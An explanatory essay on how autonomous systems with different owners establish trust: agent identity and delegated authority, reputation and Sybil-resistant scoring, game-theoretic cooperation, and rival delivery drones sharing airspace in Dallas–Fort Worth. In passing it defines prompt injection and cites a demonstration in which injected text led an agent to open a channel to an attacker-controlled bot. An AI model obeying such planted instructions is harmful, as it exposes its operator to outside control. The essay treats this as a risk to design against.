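# Trust among autonomous systems with different owners, and what happens to it as their number grows

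## What trust between systems with different owners involves

Trust between autonomous systems is the problem of how one machine, or the people who run it, can decide whether to rely on a machine that somebody else controls. Autonomous systems act without step-by-step human control. They include delivery drones, vehicles and software agents. An agent plans and acts towards a goal with limited human input, and is usually built on a language model. A system's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. When one operator runs all the machines, ordinary management handles much of the problem. It is harder when machines with different operators meet, often for the first time and for a few seconds, and one must act on what the other sends.

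A manufacturer's purchasing agent might ask the agent of a supplier it has never dealt with to quote a price and delivery date for 5,000 bearings. The reply may arrive within a second, but the manufacturer has to settle five questions before acting on it: Who operates the agent that replied? Does that agent have the authority to commit its principal, the person or organisation it acts for? Is it competent, so that the delivery date comes from a real production schedule? Will the supplier keep to the terms once the manufacturer has turned other offers away? Who pays if the bearings never arrive?

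Agents already handle one side of this exchange. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe agents from the company Pactum that negotiate for Walmart, within preset limits, with suppliers' human representatives. Once agents act for both sides on an open network, the two companies cannot assume that they share an identity provider, audit mechanism or payment system, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*.

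Mature technology exists for checking who operates another agent. An operator generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows which key signed the message and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not who owns the key. A certificate identifies the owner in a statement, such as "this public key belongs to Acme Bearings", that an issuer signs with its own private key. The manufacturer's software checks the issuer's signature, which may require checking a second issuer's certificate for the first, and so on up to a trust anchor, an issuer that the manufacturer accepts without further proof. Certificates usually expire on a set date.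 If a key leaks before then, the issuer has to revoke the certificate, which means withdrawing it and telling those who rely on it. Web browsers run the same kind of check when they open a secure page.

A valid certificate does not answer the other four questions. A signature on a quotation shows that it was signed with the supplier's key, but the delivery date can still be wrong. The model or prompt running under the supplier's name can also change overnight. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes an architecture for agents of different organisations. It requires an identifier that outsiders can check and, separately, a check on which model and prompt are actually running, because an agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the prompt.

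A system dealing with another owner's agent needs separate evidence of what that agent is authorised to do. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the human who answers for it, from delegation, a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns a trading agent and signs a credential (a signed statement about a system that others can check) allowing it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. An expiry time does not help if the owner changes their mind before then. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its own records. The agent, which read the limit only at the start, closes the deal above $10,000, leaving the company with only the marketplace's dispute process for recourse.

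*Provable Authority* (2026) instead proposes checking an agent's authority at the moment of commitment. The protocol consults the organisation's current record of who may commit it to what, the same record that governs human staff. It then reserves the amount against both the per-transaction and overall limits before issuing a single-use credential. It reserves the amount first because an agent can run many negotiations at once, each within the agent's limit but together far beyond it.

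Competence is harder to certify, partly because the two sides may use the same word differently. A "delivery date" can be the day the bearings leave the factory or the day they arrive, and both agents would process the order without raising an error. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists liability among the open research problems because nobody has settled whose evidence governs when a chain of agents from several organisations causes harm, or which records each organisation must keep.

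### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is one party's belief, strong enough to act on, that another can and will do what is wanted of it. Trustworthiness is the property of the other party that warrants this belief. Either can easily exist without the other. Buyers may place plenty of orders with a practised cheat and none with an honest supplier that has no record.

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, divide the belief into competence and willingness, and add that whoever trusts is vulnerable, since the other side can let them down. Willingness is an awkward word for software, but for the supplier's agent it depends on the supplier's incentives, the supplier's instructions, and whether the model follows those instructions. The model can fail to follow them without the supplier knowing, for instance because of prompt injection, where someone plants text that the agent treats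 as an instruction.

Trust also depends on the task. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes it as a judgement about whether reliance is warranted in a given context, rather than a fixed property of a system. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero distinguish reputation, a public record of past conduct, from trust, which they treat as a private threshold that varies with the job. An agent with an excellent record can still miss the threshold for a high-stakes task.

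Suppose the manufacturer gains G if the supplier delivers, loses L if it does not, and puts the probability of delivery at p. Ordering pays on average when pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L). With $1,000 to gain and $250 to lose, p has to exceed 0.2. If a missing part would stop a production line and cost $9,000, p has to exceed 0.9, even though the supplier and the bearings are the same. The formula ignores the cost of checking and any dislike of risk, and it helps only if p is roughly right. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models make this difficult because they tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

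So a deal with a stranger becomes worthwhile either when the manufacturer has better grounds for p or when something shrinks L.

### Six bases of trust

Hu and Rong compare six bases for trust that agents' protocols can use. The easiest to set up is self-description, which they call a claim. The supplier's agent publishes a profile of what it sells and under which policies. The profile needs almost no infrastructure and can include details, such as current availability, that no outside body could certify continuously. But nobody has checked it, and a language model may overstate its own abilities without anyone intending to deceive.

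With a third-party credential, or "brief" in their terms, a customer relies on an issuer's word instead of the supplier's. For example, an auditor signs a statement that the supplier passed a quality inspection. The supplier can use the credential at first contact with a customer and reuse it with others. But the credential is only as reliable as its issuer, and it can go out of date. A supplier that passed in January may have lost its best engineers by June. A certificate for one product line also doesn't cover another.

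Proof, in this comparison, means cryptographic evidence that a particular action or computation took place. Some processors can attest which program they are running, and a zero-knowledge proof can establish a fact, such as that the buyer has sufficient funds, without disclosing the figures behind it. The manufacturer then needs no history with the other side. However, proofs take a lot of computation to produce and cover only what someone can specify in advance, and an agent can prove that it carried out a policy even if the policy is bad.

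Reputation may still help where nobody can write a formal test. It can reflect punctuality, politeness about returns and other qualities that only customers see, and it adjusts as conduct changes. But it builds slowly, and newcomers have none. It also works only if parties expect to deal again and cannot easily praise themselves by posing as many customers (a Sybil attack).

The remaining two bases, stake and constraint, mainly change the consequences of a failure. With a stake, the supplier deposits money that it forfeits if it breaks the terms. That gives even an unknown party a reason to perform, and the forfeited sum can go to whoever suffered the loss. It does not deter a supplier that stands to gain more from cheating than the deposit is worth, and large deposits favour rich firms. Constraint limits what an agent can do. The manufacturer caps the order, pays on delivery and gives the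 supplier's agent no access to its internal systems. These limits do not depend on the other side's intentions, but they also rule out useful business, and software barriers sometimes fail. Hu and Rong describe constraint as a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it, which seems right, because the manufacturer could use it even with a supplier it believed to be dishonest.

They conclude that no single basis for trust is enough, and that the mix should depend on how much harm an action can do. A request for a quotation needs little more than self-descriptions and credentials. A small, reversible payment needs a signed authorisation and perhaps a refundable deposit. For consequential actions, they want proofs or several independent validators, plus a stake sized to the worst loss. Where lives are at risk, they also want human oversight.

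This is an analysis of designs and includes no trials showing that the recommended mix performs better than another. It also fits computation better than trade in goods. When a lorry is late, there is no cryptographic proof of who was at fault, so a deposit against lateness is only as reliable as the arbitrator who decides when the supplier forfeits it.

### Three tiers of governance

Whether such an arbitrator exists depends on the rules that bind both sides. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

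In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. For example, a purchasing agent might query the scheduling agent of another plant in the same company. Trust rests on provenance, because the company knows where both agents came from, can read both sets of logs and can switch either one off. Mistakes still pass from agent to agent, but someone has authority over every agent involved.

The second tier is federated governance, in which several organisations run their systems under agreed, enforceable rules. For example, the manufacturer and the supplier might both join a marketplace. An agreement sets out obligations, liability and how disputes are handled, and shared infrastructure provides message formats, identities and logs. Trust is mediated because the manufacturer relies on the marketplace's rules and vetting instead of its own knowledge of the supplier. Reid and colleagues compare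 this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which passes from one national regulator's jurisdiction to another's and is routine because both regulators work within the framework of the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Existing ways of sharing logins between companies need further work before they can support agents. They assume a stable human identity, a single login and a relationship arranged beforehand. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that agents break these assumptions by creating sub-agents on demand and by acting in chains that cross four or five organisational boundaries, and that no organisation can reconstruct or verify these chains alone.

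The third tier is the open environment, where anyone's agents may take part and no authority governs them all. Here, the purchasing agent has found the supplier on the web. Trust is "verified or absent", in the report's phrase. Good behaviour so far is weak evidence, because an adversary can behave well until the large order arrives. An operator can respond by narrowing what its own agent may do, or by joining voluntary standards for identity and reputation and dealing mainly with others who have joined. The cryptographic formats for this exist, but Reid and colleagues find that there is no widely trusted issuer. They contrast this with Let's Encrypt, which made website certificates free and automatic.

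An operator enters a tier by choosing where to deploy its agents, regardless of what they can technically do. It can also enter the open tier without noticing. In a demonstration that the report cites, the security firm Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an agent set up a new chat connection, through which the agent accepted messages from a bot the attacker controlled.

The three tiers sort real cases well, but the evidence for them is uneven. The firms that the Gradient Institute consulted up to mid-2026 mostly used agents internally or gave customer-facing agents very narrow tasks, and much of its report's account of open environments describes what could happen.

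### Pairs and hubs

Federated governance also requires fewer agreements when there are many parties. If every party signs a separate agreement with every other, each of n parties needs n − 1 agreements, and because each agreement covers two parties, the total is n(n − 1)/2. Ten parties need 45 agreements and a thousand need 499,500, and the next party to join has to negotiate 1,000 more. With a shared hub, such as a marketplace or a common certificate issuer, each party signs once, so a thousand parties need a thousand agreements and a newcomer needs one.

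The larger figure is a maximum, since hardly any company deals with all the others. If each of the thousand has 20 partners, 10,000 agreements are enough. But this assumes that companies know their partners in advance, and much of the appeal of an agent that searches the market is that it finds suppliers nobody had thought of.

Relying on a central coordinator or a credential issuer reduces the number of agreements the parties need, but makes them dependent on it. Tomašev and colleagues describe a central coordinator as a single point of failure, and as a bottleneck once requests exceed its computing capacity. If an attacker compromises an issuer, or the issuer grows careless, its credentials mislead everyone who accepts them.

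The hub also gains power over its members. Hu and Rong warn that heavy reliance on a few issuers creates choke points, and that lists of approved participants slow down newcomers and may concentrate power in the platform that keeps the list. By expelling a supplier, the hub can cut it off from all its customers at once, which no single customer could do. Membership also does not establish whether a particular supplier is any good.

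Several hubs would spread the risk while adding few agreements. Ten hubs that all recognise one another need 45 agreements among themselves, and a thousand members with one agreement each bring the total to 1,045. The hubs must also accept each other's credentials, and Reid and colleagues report that no institution is clearly responsible for the layer joining different vendors' identity systems. Zhu and colleagues see a role for blockchains as shared records that many parties maintain and no single party owns, but concede that a blockchain cannot determine whether the information on it is true.

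Chains of delegation can also reduce the number of agreements needed. If the supplier's agent passes the transport to a carrier, the manufacturer does not need a separate agreement with the carrier. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues describe, the supplier's agent monitors the carrier's agent and sends the manufacturer a signed report. The manufacturer then depends on how well the supplier checks its subcontractors. To address this, they propose that a trusted third party certify the supplier's monitoring. If many suppliers use the same certifier, it becomes a hub too.

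## How cooperation depends on the number of parties

The manufacturer would need fewer certifiers and arbitrators if its suppliers had their own reasons to deliver. Their main reason would be the prospect of future business. Game theory can help calculate how much future business is enough to make suppliers deliver, and how that amount changes as the market grows.

### Two parties

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two parties make a deal, and each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep to it or cheat. If both keep to it, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cheating earns more points whatever the other side does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so in a single deal both cheat and get 1 point each.

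Now suppose the same two parties deal round after round, and a point in the next round is worth d points today. This d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1, and one can read it as the chance that there will be a next round. Each party keeps to its deals until the other cheats, and from then on always cheats. A party that stays honest gets 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A party that cheats now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Honesty pays at least as well when

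3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d has to be at least 0.5.

The same threshold follows from counting later rounds. A system that cheats gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is d/(1 − d), which is 1 when d is 0.5. So with these payoffs, a system does at least as well by being honest if it expects at least one more round with a system that will punish it for cheating.

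### Many parties

Next, let n parties pair off at random each round. Each remembers who has cheated it but knows nothing about anyone else's deals. A cheat still gains 2 points, but it meets its victim again in only one round out of n − 1 on average, and everybody else goes on treating it as honest. The expected cost of cheating falls to 2/(n − 1) times d/(1 − d), so honesty pays only if

d/(1 − d) ≥ n − 1, or d ≥ (n − 1)/n.

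The required d is again 0.5 for two parties, but it rises to 0.9 for 10 and 0.999 for 1,000, where a potential cheat must expect 999 further rounds to be deterred. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the theory, gives the general condition that punishment by the victim alone works only if (1 − d)n is small, so that each pair meets often. Software can help because agents that complete a round every second have a d much closer to 1 than merchants who meet once a month. But this advantage disappears if the number of parties grows as fast as the pace of dealing.

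If everyone can read a shared record, the condition for cooperation no longer depends on n. When all later partners refuse to deal honestly with a known cheat, the cheat gets 1 point in every later round, so the threshold for d returns to the two-party value of 0.5. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) proves a similar result for a milder punishment, in which the cheat's next partner cheats it once and there is no further punishment. With the payoffs used here, cheating earns 5 + 0 over two rounds and honesty earns 3 + 3d, so d has to be at least 2/3. This threshold is higher because one bad round deters less than a permanent boycott, but it does not depend on n either.

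The record has to distinguish cheating from punishment, though. If a supplier cheats a known cheat, a bare log of who cheated whom makes both look equally bad. Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a label attached to each party, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, is enough to sustain cooperation if the community updates it systematically.

The number of inspections behind a record also has to grow with the market. Suppose each act of cheating is recorded with probability s, and parties are punished only for recorded cheating. The threshold becomes 1/(1 + s), which is about 0.91 if one act in ten is recorded. If inspectors can check only ten parties a round, s is 10/n, and with 1,000 parties the threshold is back up to 0.99. Wolitzky reports a general theorem to the same effect, in which cooperation depends on how patient the parties are relative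 to the amount of information available per party.

Someone also has to report honestly on how each party behaved. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other. Wolitzky describes a study of transactions in 2006 and 2007 which found that sellers tended to rate buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. A buyer who expected retaliation had reason not to report a bad seller. In 2008, eBay switched to a system in which only sellers were rated.

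### Punishment without a record

Cooperation can survive without any record if cheating spreads distrust. Suppose each party keeps its deals until another party cheats it, and then cheats everyone. The first cheater's victim cheats its next partner, who cheats the next one, and the number of cheaters roughly doubles each round. Among 1,000 parties, at average rates of spread, more than half are cheating after ten rounds and nearly all after thirteen. The party that started it then has nobody left to exploit, so it has a reason not to start.

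Kandori showed that this can work even if the parties cannot recognise one another. The time distrust takes to spread grows only with the logarithm of n, so cooperation requires a much lower d than when victims punish alone. For 1,000 parties, a rough calculation with the payoffs above gives a threshold of about 0.93, compared with 0.999.

A patient party that has just been cheated may prefer to keep cooperating for a while instead of punishing, because cheating its next partner speeds up a collapse that will hurt it too. Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) solves this problem by having the parties occasionally restart cooperation in response to a public random signal. This softens the punishment until it is only just enough to deter a party from starting a collapse. Once a collapse is under way, cheating becomes more attractive because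 more of the other parties are already cheating, so victims have no reason to keep cooperating.

The restarts also limit the damage from accidents. Under Kandori's simple rule, one lost message that looks like cheating permanently ends cooperation for everyone. Under Ellison's rule, cooperation resumes after a while, so mistakes do little harm as long as they are rare across the whole population. If each of 1,000 parties makes a mistake once in 1,000 rounds, the population averages one mistake per round and hardly ever stops punishing.

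A few parties that always cheat do more damage than accidents. A faulty agent, or one that an attacker controls, could behave like this. Wolitzky and his co-author Takuo Sugaya proved that if each party has even a small independent chance of being one that always cheats, cooperation among parties that cannot recognise one another breaks down once n is large enough, however close d is to 1. In a large population, nobody can tell whether there are, say, 10 such parties or 11. An honest party could therefore start behaving like one of them with almost no effect on how others behave, and it would gain by doing so. Every honest party can work this out, so they all cheat.

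Recognising partners does not help much if each pair rarely meets. A party learns only one thing per round, whether its current partner cheated, so it needs about n rounds to learn something about all n parties. By then, punishment comes too late to deter cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that cooperation becomes possible again, under fairly mild conditions, if partners gossip before each deal, telling each other what they think of all the other parties. The information per round then grows with n. Agents could exchange a list of a thousand names in a fraction of a second, so gossip should be easier for them than for people.

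### The record-keeper

Milgrom and colleagues studied a record held by one person. Their model draws on the fairs of Champagne, a centre of European trade in the 12th and 13th centuries. Merchants there often sold by sample and promised to deliver later. If the goods were poor, a judge could rule against the seller but had little power over one who had gone home to a distant town.

In the model, traders never meet the same partner twice. Before a deal, each can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. After the deal, a trader who was cheated can bring a complaint, at some cost, and the judge awards damages. The cheat is free not to pay, but the judge records the unpaid judgment and shows it to anyone who asks. Traders refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment.

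Traders pay the fee to check a partner because the judge hears complaints only from traders who checked first. A trader who skips the check has no recourse, and his partner, knowing this, cheats him. Without this rule, a trader might leave the expense to others, since checking helps to deter cheating in general and most of the benefit goes to other people.

The damages must also be large enough to cancel the cheat's gain and make complaining worthwhile for the victim, but no larger than the value of the cheat's future trade, or he will leave instead of paying. In the example above, honest trade is worth 2 points more per round than mutual cheating. If the judge's fee is q points and complaining is cheap enough, the system works when d is at least 2/(4 − q). If the check is free, the threshold is 0.5, as before. A fee of 1 point, half the profit from honest trade, raises it to 2/3. In a harsher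 case that Milgrom and colleagues calculate, cheating brings in seven times as much as honest trade, a complaint costs three times the profit on a deal, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. The system still works there at a d of 0.9, and none of these conditions depends on the number of traders.

A corrupt judge might threaten to report a false judgment against an honest trader who refuses to pay a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can sometimes resist this. Each trader expects that paying once will lead to endless demands, so he refuses and stays away, and the judge loses a fee. They consider it harder to stop bribes from traders who do have unpaid judgments, and they do not solve this case. With a fee of 1 point, a known cheat whose record the judge hides can make 4 points from the next victim instead of 1, and can offer the judge part of the difference.

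The model also covers only one trading centre. Milgrom and colleagues count this as a weakness, because a merchant could cheat at a smaller fair and return to Champagne with a clean record. Agents that trade in several marketplaces could do the same unless the marketplaces share their records.

The history behind the model is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) re-examined the fairs in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* and found that public institutions, rather than private judges, enforced contracts there. The model's mathematics does not depend on the history, but if they are right, the fairs are poor evidence that a record-keeper without public authority can support large-scale trade in practice.

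### Cheap identities

All of these records link conduct to a name, and a new name online can be free. If newcomers receive the same trust as everyone else, a party can cheat, change its name and cheat again, taking 5 points every round.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation can survive when names are free. In their model, everyone can read the complete history of every name, and players occasionally make mistakes. Each round, a fixed share of the players leaves and the same number of new ones arrive. Friedman and Resnick found that cooperation can last only if established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who must keep to their deals anyway until they have a record of their own. They call this paying dues.

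With these payoffs, a newcomer who pays dues gets 0 instead of 3. If established players demand dues with probability q, an established player who cheats gains 2 points now and expects to lose 3q in the next round, after coming back under a new name. This loss deters cheating only if 3qd is at least 2. When d is 0.9, q has to be about 0.74, so established players would cheat newcomers roughly three times out of four. This calculation leaves out the small income that established players get from newcomers. eBay sellers treated newcomers in a similar but milder way when they shipped at once to established buyers but waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear.

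The dues fall on honest newcomers. On a scale where full cooperation is worth 1 and universal cheating 0, Friedman and Resnick calculate that the best a large population can reach is 1 − a/(2 − a), where a is the fraction of players replaced each round. This is about 0.95 if a tenth are replaced and 0.995 if a hundredth are. They prove that no other arrangement does noticeably better if a is below 0.3. Any arrangement must leave newcomers far enough behind established players to deter name-changing, and the least wasteful way to do that is to transfer points from newcomers to established players.

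An entry fee has the same effect without the cheating, but a fee high enough to deter rich players keeps out poor ones. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person only one name per marketplace. An intermediary would check who the person is and sign a new public key for them. The person disguises the key before sending it and removes the disguise afterwards, leaving a valid signature on a key that the intermediary has never seen. The intermediary knows that the person has a name but not which one, although it might guess if the name appears in the market straight away. Full cooperation is possible again, except for mistakes, but it depends on an institution that can tell people apart.

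### Sybil attacks

A party can also use many names at once. In "The Sybil Attack" (2002), which introduced the term, Douceur argued that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric method can detect false names, or Sybils, from the pattern of ratings, even though Sybils mostly praise one another. The computer scientist Jonathan Traupman explains that in a symmetric system, relabelling the participants leaves the scores unchanged, so a party's score depends only on its position in the pattern of ratings.

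In the proof, an attacker copies the whole market. Suppose that 1,000 suppliers and customers have rated one another, and that one supplier has the top score. The attacker creates 1,000 false identities and has them rate one another exactly as the real ones did. A symmetric method gives both halves of the resulting record the same scores, so the top supplier's double scores as high as the top supplier, and the attacker can trade under the double's name. The only symmetric method immune to this attack gives everyone the same score, which makes it useless. Copying the ratings is easy when they are public, and a script can create 1,000 identities in minutes.

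The solution is to give up symmetry and measure trust from particular parties that there is independent reason to trust. The false half of the network may be a perfect copy of the real half, but it has few links to those parties. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) uses this in a voting system that limits false votes to roughly the number of links that real users have formed with the attacker, however many identities the attacker creates. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that limits the damage from each malicious user, and the worst-case loss per honest user does not depend on the number of users.

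### EigenTrust

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, shows what the choice of starting point does. Each party i first counts its good deals with party j and subtracts the bad ones, which gives s_ij. Negative totals count as zero. The method then divides each party's ratings by their sum, so that everyone has one unit of trust to hand out:

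c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

A rating should count for more if it comes from a party that others trust. So the overall score t_j is the sum of the ratings that j receives, each weighted by the score of the party that gave it:

t_j = Σ_i c_ij t_i

A computer can start with equal scores and apply the formula repeatedly until they settle.

In an example with three parties, A has had three good deals with B and one with C, so it gives 3/4 of its trust to B and 1/4 to C. B trusts only A. C has had one good deal with each of the others, so it gives each 1/2 of its trust. The formula settles at trust scores of 0.47 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.12 for C.

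Now C creates a second identity, D, and the two report thousands of good deals with each other. C's ratings of A and B become negligible, and D rates nobody except C. A still passes a quarter of its trust to C each round, but almost none comes back. The scores of A and B shrink each round until C and D hold almost all the trust.

To prevent this, EigenTrust reserves a share w of all trust for parties chosen in advance:

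t_j = (1 − w) Σ_i c_ij t_i + w p_j

Here p_j is the part of the reserved share that goes to j. If A is the only pre-trusted party and w is 0.2, the scores settle at the values in the last column.

| | C alone, no pre-trusted party | C and D, no pre-trusted party | C and D, A pre-trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.41 | 0 | 0.23 |
| C, with D where it exists | 0.12 | 1 | 0.38 |

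The attack still benefits C, whose own score is 0.21, about twice what it would be with A pre-trusted and no D. But adding more identities doesn't help C any further. Trust can reach C and its Sybils only through A's rating, and they lose a fifth of what they hold each round, so their total stays at 0.38 whether there is one Sybil or a million. To raise that total, C has to get more good ratings from real parties.

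The method therefore needs a list of pre-trusted parties, and somebody has to choose them. These parties serve as trust anchors, and an attacker who gets onto the list gains much more than one who creates Sybils. The scores are also relative, since they always add up to 1. In a market of 1,000 parties, the average is 0.001. The manufacturer can use the scores to rank suppliers, but not to find the probability of delivery, which it needs to decide whether to order.

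### Where AI agents break the assumptions

These models treat a party as a single decision-maker that makes one deal per round and later bears the consequences. AI agents fit this badly, partly because an operator can copy them. Wolitzky describes a result by Bernheim and Whinston that the threshold stays the same if a party deals in many markets at once, because cheating everywhere also brings punishment everywhere. But a sudden increase in deals can raise it. An agent that has made one honest deal per round could run k copies under its good name and cheat k partners before the record is updated. It gains 2k points and loses 2 in each later round, so the threshold rises to k/(k + 1). For 1,000 copies that is 0.999, the same as for 1,000 parties with no shared record. A record that counts commitments as agents make them, rather than after delivery, would keep k small.

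The model behind a name can also change. The operator still bears the consequences, so it still has a reason to behave, but the old record is a much weaker guide to what the agent will do. Hu and Rong therefore want ways to reset or revoke trust quickly. But if every update wipes the record, an honest supplier has to earn trust as a newcomer again each time. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, this raises a, the share of newcomers in each round. If updates leave the record alone, an operator can build a reputation with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one.

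Finally, the results above on mistakes and incurable cheats assume that these occur independently, but many agents run on the same underlying model. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 agents share a model, and that a certain kind of message, which turns up about once in a thousand rounds, makes it break its agreements. Each of these agents fails about once in a thousand rounds, as it could if mistakes were independent. But hundreds of rounds pass without a failure, and then 400 agents with excellent reputations fail together. Spreading orders across several suppliers gives little protection if their agents are among the 400. Good ratings from many agents are also weaker evidence if those agents share a model, because they may all miss the same fault.

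## Rival delivery drones sharing airspace in Dallas–Fort Worth

The penalties in these models come after a party has cheated, which is too late to prevent a mid-air collision. Operators that share airspace therefore have to coordinate their drones' flights before takeoff. In the suburbs of Dallas–Fort Worth, the competing delivery companies Wing and Flytrex have done this automatically since May 2025. Their drones cross some of the same neighbourhoods, out of sight of the people responsible for them.

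Under the plan in the *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation* (2023) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, drone operators keep their own flights apart by sharing data, and the FAA sets the rules. The drones fly below 400 feet, where the FAA provides no air traffic services, so air traffic controllers do not separate them. Each operator files its flights through a service supplier, whose software exchanges plans with the other suppliers. This is a form of federated governance in which the FAA decides who may take part.

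### From plan to landing

Suppliers exchange flight plans under ASTM International's technical standard F3548-21, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). A plan consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time, and the drone is supposed to stay inside them. The blocks include a margin for navigation errors, wind and late departure, so a drone that flies more accurately can reserve less space. Only the drone's own supplier needs to know how accurately it flies, because everyone else works with the finished blocks.

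Before filing a plan, the supplier consults a shared database called the Discovery and Synchronization Service (DSS), which divides the map into grid cells. The DSS returns every plan that touches the same cells as the new plan at the same time, with contact details for the supplier that manages it. Because the cells are coarse, the results can include flights that only pass nearby, but they include every flight that overlaps.

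The supplier then gets the exact blocks directly from the rivals' suppliers and compares them with its own. Two plans conflict if any of their blocks share a point in space and overlap in time. ASTM lets each supplier decide how to resolve a conflict, for instance by choosing a different route or a later departure. If no free route exists, the drone stays on the ground. Otherwise the supplier adds the plan to the DSS, and the drone can take off at its scheduled time.

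During the flight, the supplier compares the drone's position reports with the reserved blocks. If the drone leaves those blocks, or the reports stop for too long, the supplier must add a block covering where the drone may go and notify the suppliers of nearby flights. Those suppliers can then ask for the drone's live position, which they cannot do while it flies as planned. The drone can resume its plan if it gets back on course within a time limit. Otherwise, the warning stays in the system until the flight ends.

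### Version numbers

A careless supplier might skip the comparison with other plans. The DSS makes this harder with version numbers. Each plan has a number that changes whenever its supplier edits the plan, and rivals receive the current number along with the exact blocks. A supplier filing a new plan must include the numbers of all the plans that the DSS lists for the same cells and times. If a number is missing or out of date, the DSS rejects the filing and returns the plans in question. InterUSS, an open-source project that maintains DSS software, runs automated tests to check that a filing with a missing number fails.

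The DSS stores only the approximate place and time of each flight and whom to contact about it. Each company's supplier keeps the exact blocks. According to an early description by InterUSS, the purpose is to transmit less data and increase privacy.

But it also means the DSS cannot check whether a new plan avoids the others. A supplier with faulty software could fetch a rival's plan, quote its number correctly and still file a plan that overlaps it. The rival can detect the overlap by subscribing to the area and receiving the details of every new plan there, but only after the plan is in the system.

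Several organisations can each host a copy of the DSS, and a supplier can switch to another copy if one fails. Rios (2024) explains in the NASA paper *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* that this design also avoided having to pick one organisation as the host. Competitors therefore don't have to let a single rival keep the register.

All the copies have to behave as a single database, however. Rios compares two separate sets of copies to prisoners in different cells who play chess on their own boards by calling out their moves, which can work but easily leads to mistakes. Marketplaces can use several hubs that accept one another's members, but here suppliers on different hubs could reserve the same airspace at the same time.

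### Two drones over one street corner

Suppose company A has filed a flight, A1, that will cross a street corner between 12:04:00 and 12:05:30. At 11:58:00, company B's supplier plans a delivery that would cross the same corner at the same height between 12:05:00 and 12:06:00.

| Plan | Time reserved over the corner |
|---|---|
| A1 | 12:04:00–12:05:30 |
| B, first attempt | 12:05:00–12:06:00 |
| B, delayed by 45 seconds | 12:05:45–12:06:45 |
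| A2 | 12:06:40–12:08:00 |
| B, delayed by 35 seconds | 12:05:35–12:06:35 |

The DSS lists A1, and B's supplier fetches A1's blocks from A's supplier. The plans overlap for 30 seconds, so B's supplier delays take-off by 45 seconds. Meanwhile, A's supplier files a second flight, A2. B's supplier files at 11:58:03 with only A1's version number, so the DSS rejects the plan. B's supplier fetches A2, finds a five-second overlap and cuts the delay to 35 seconds. B now fits between A1 and A2 with five seconds to spare on each side, and the DSS accepts the plan.

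Then, at 12:05:20, A1 develops a fault and drifts off course. A's supplier adds a block that covers the corner until 12:06:30 and notifies B's supplier. B's drone is due there in 15 seconds. B has to get out of the way even though it kept to its plan, but the standard lets it choose how. Its drone might wait where it is, if its current block allows, or take another route. The standard doesn't cover dodging a drone that is already close, which depends on other equipment. If A's supplier misses or hides the fault, B gets no warning.

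### The published results

Wing and Flytrex announced their results on 25 June 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026), they flew about 8,000 delivery operations in January and February 2026 in two areas they share, Little Elm and Wylie. In Wylie, a Wing base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Both companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, and their operations overlapped for more than ten hours a day. Combined daily flights rose by 215% from January to February. The companies report that the automated traffic management system kept all flight plans separate and that no airspace conflicts occurred.

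The companies reported these figures themselves, and both want the system to succeed. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) quotes Shai Karassikov, a Flytrex product manager, who calls the results a proof of concept for the whole industry. Karassikov also co-chairs the technical committee of the US scheme.

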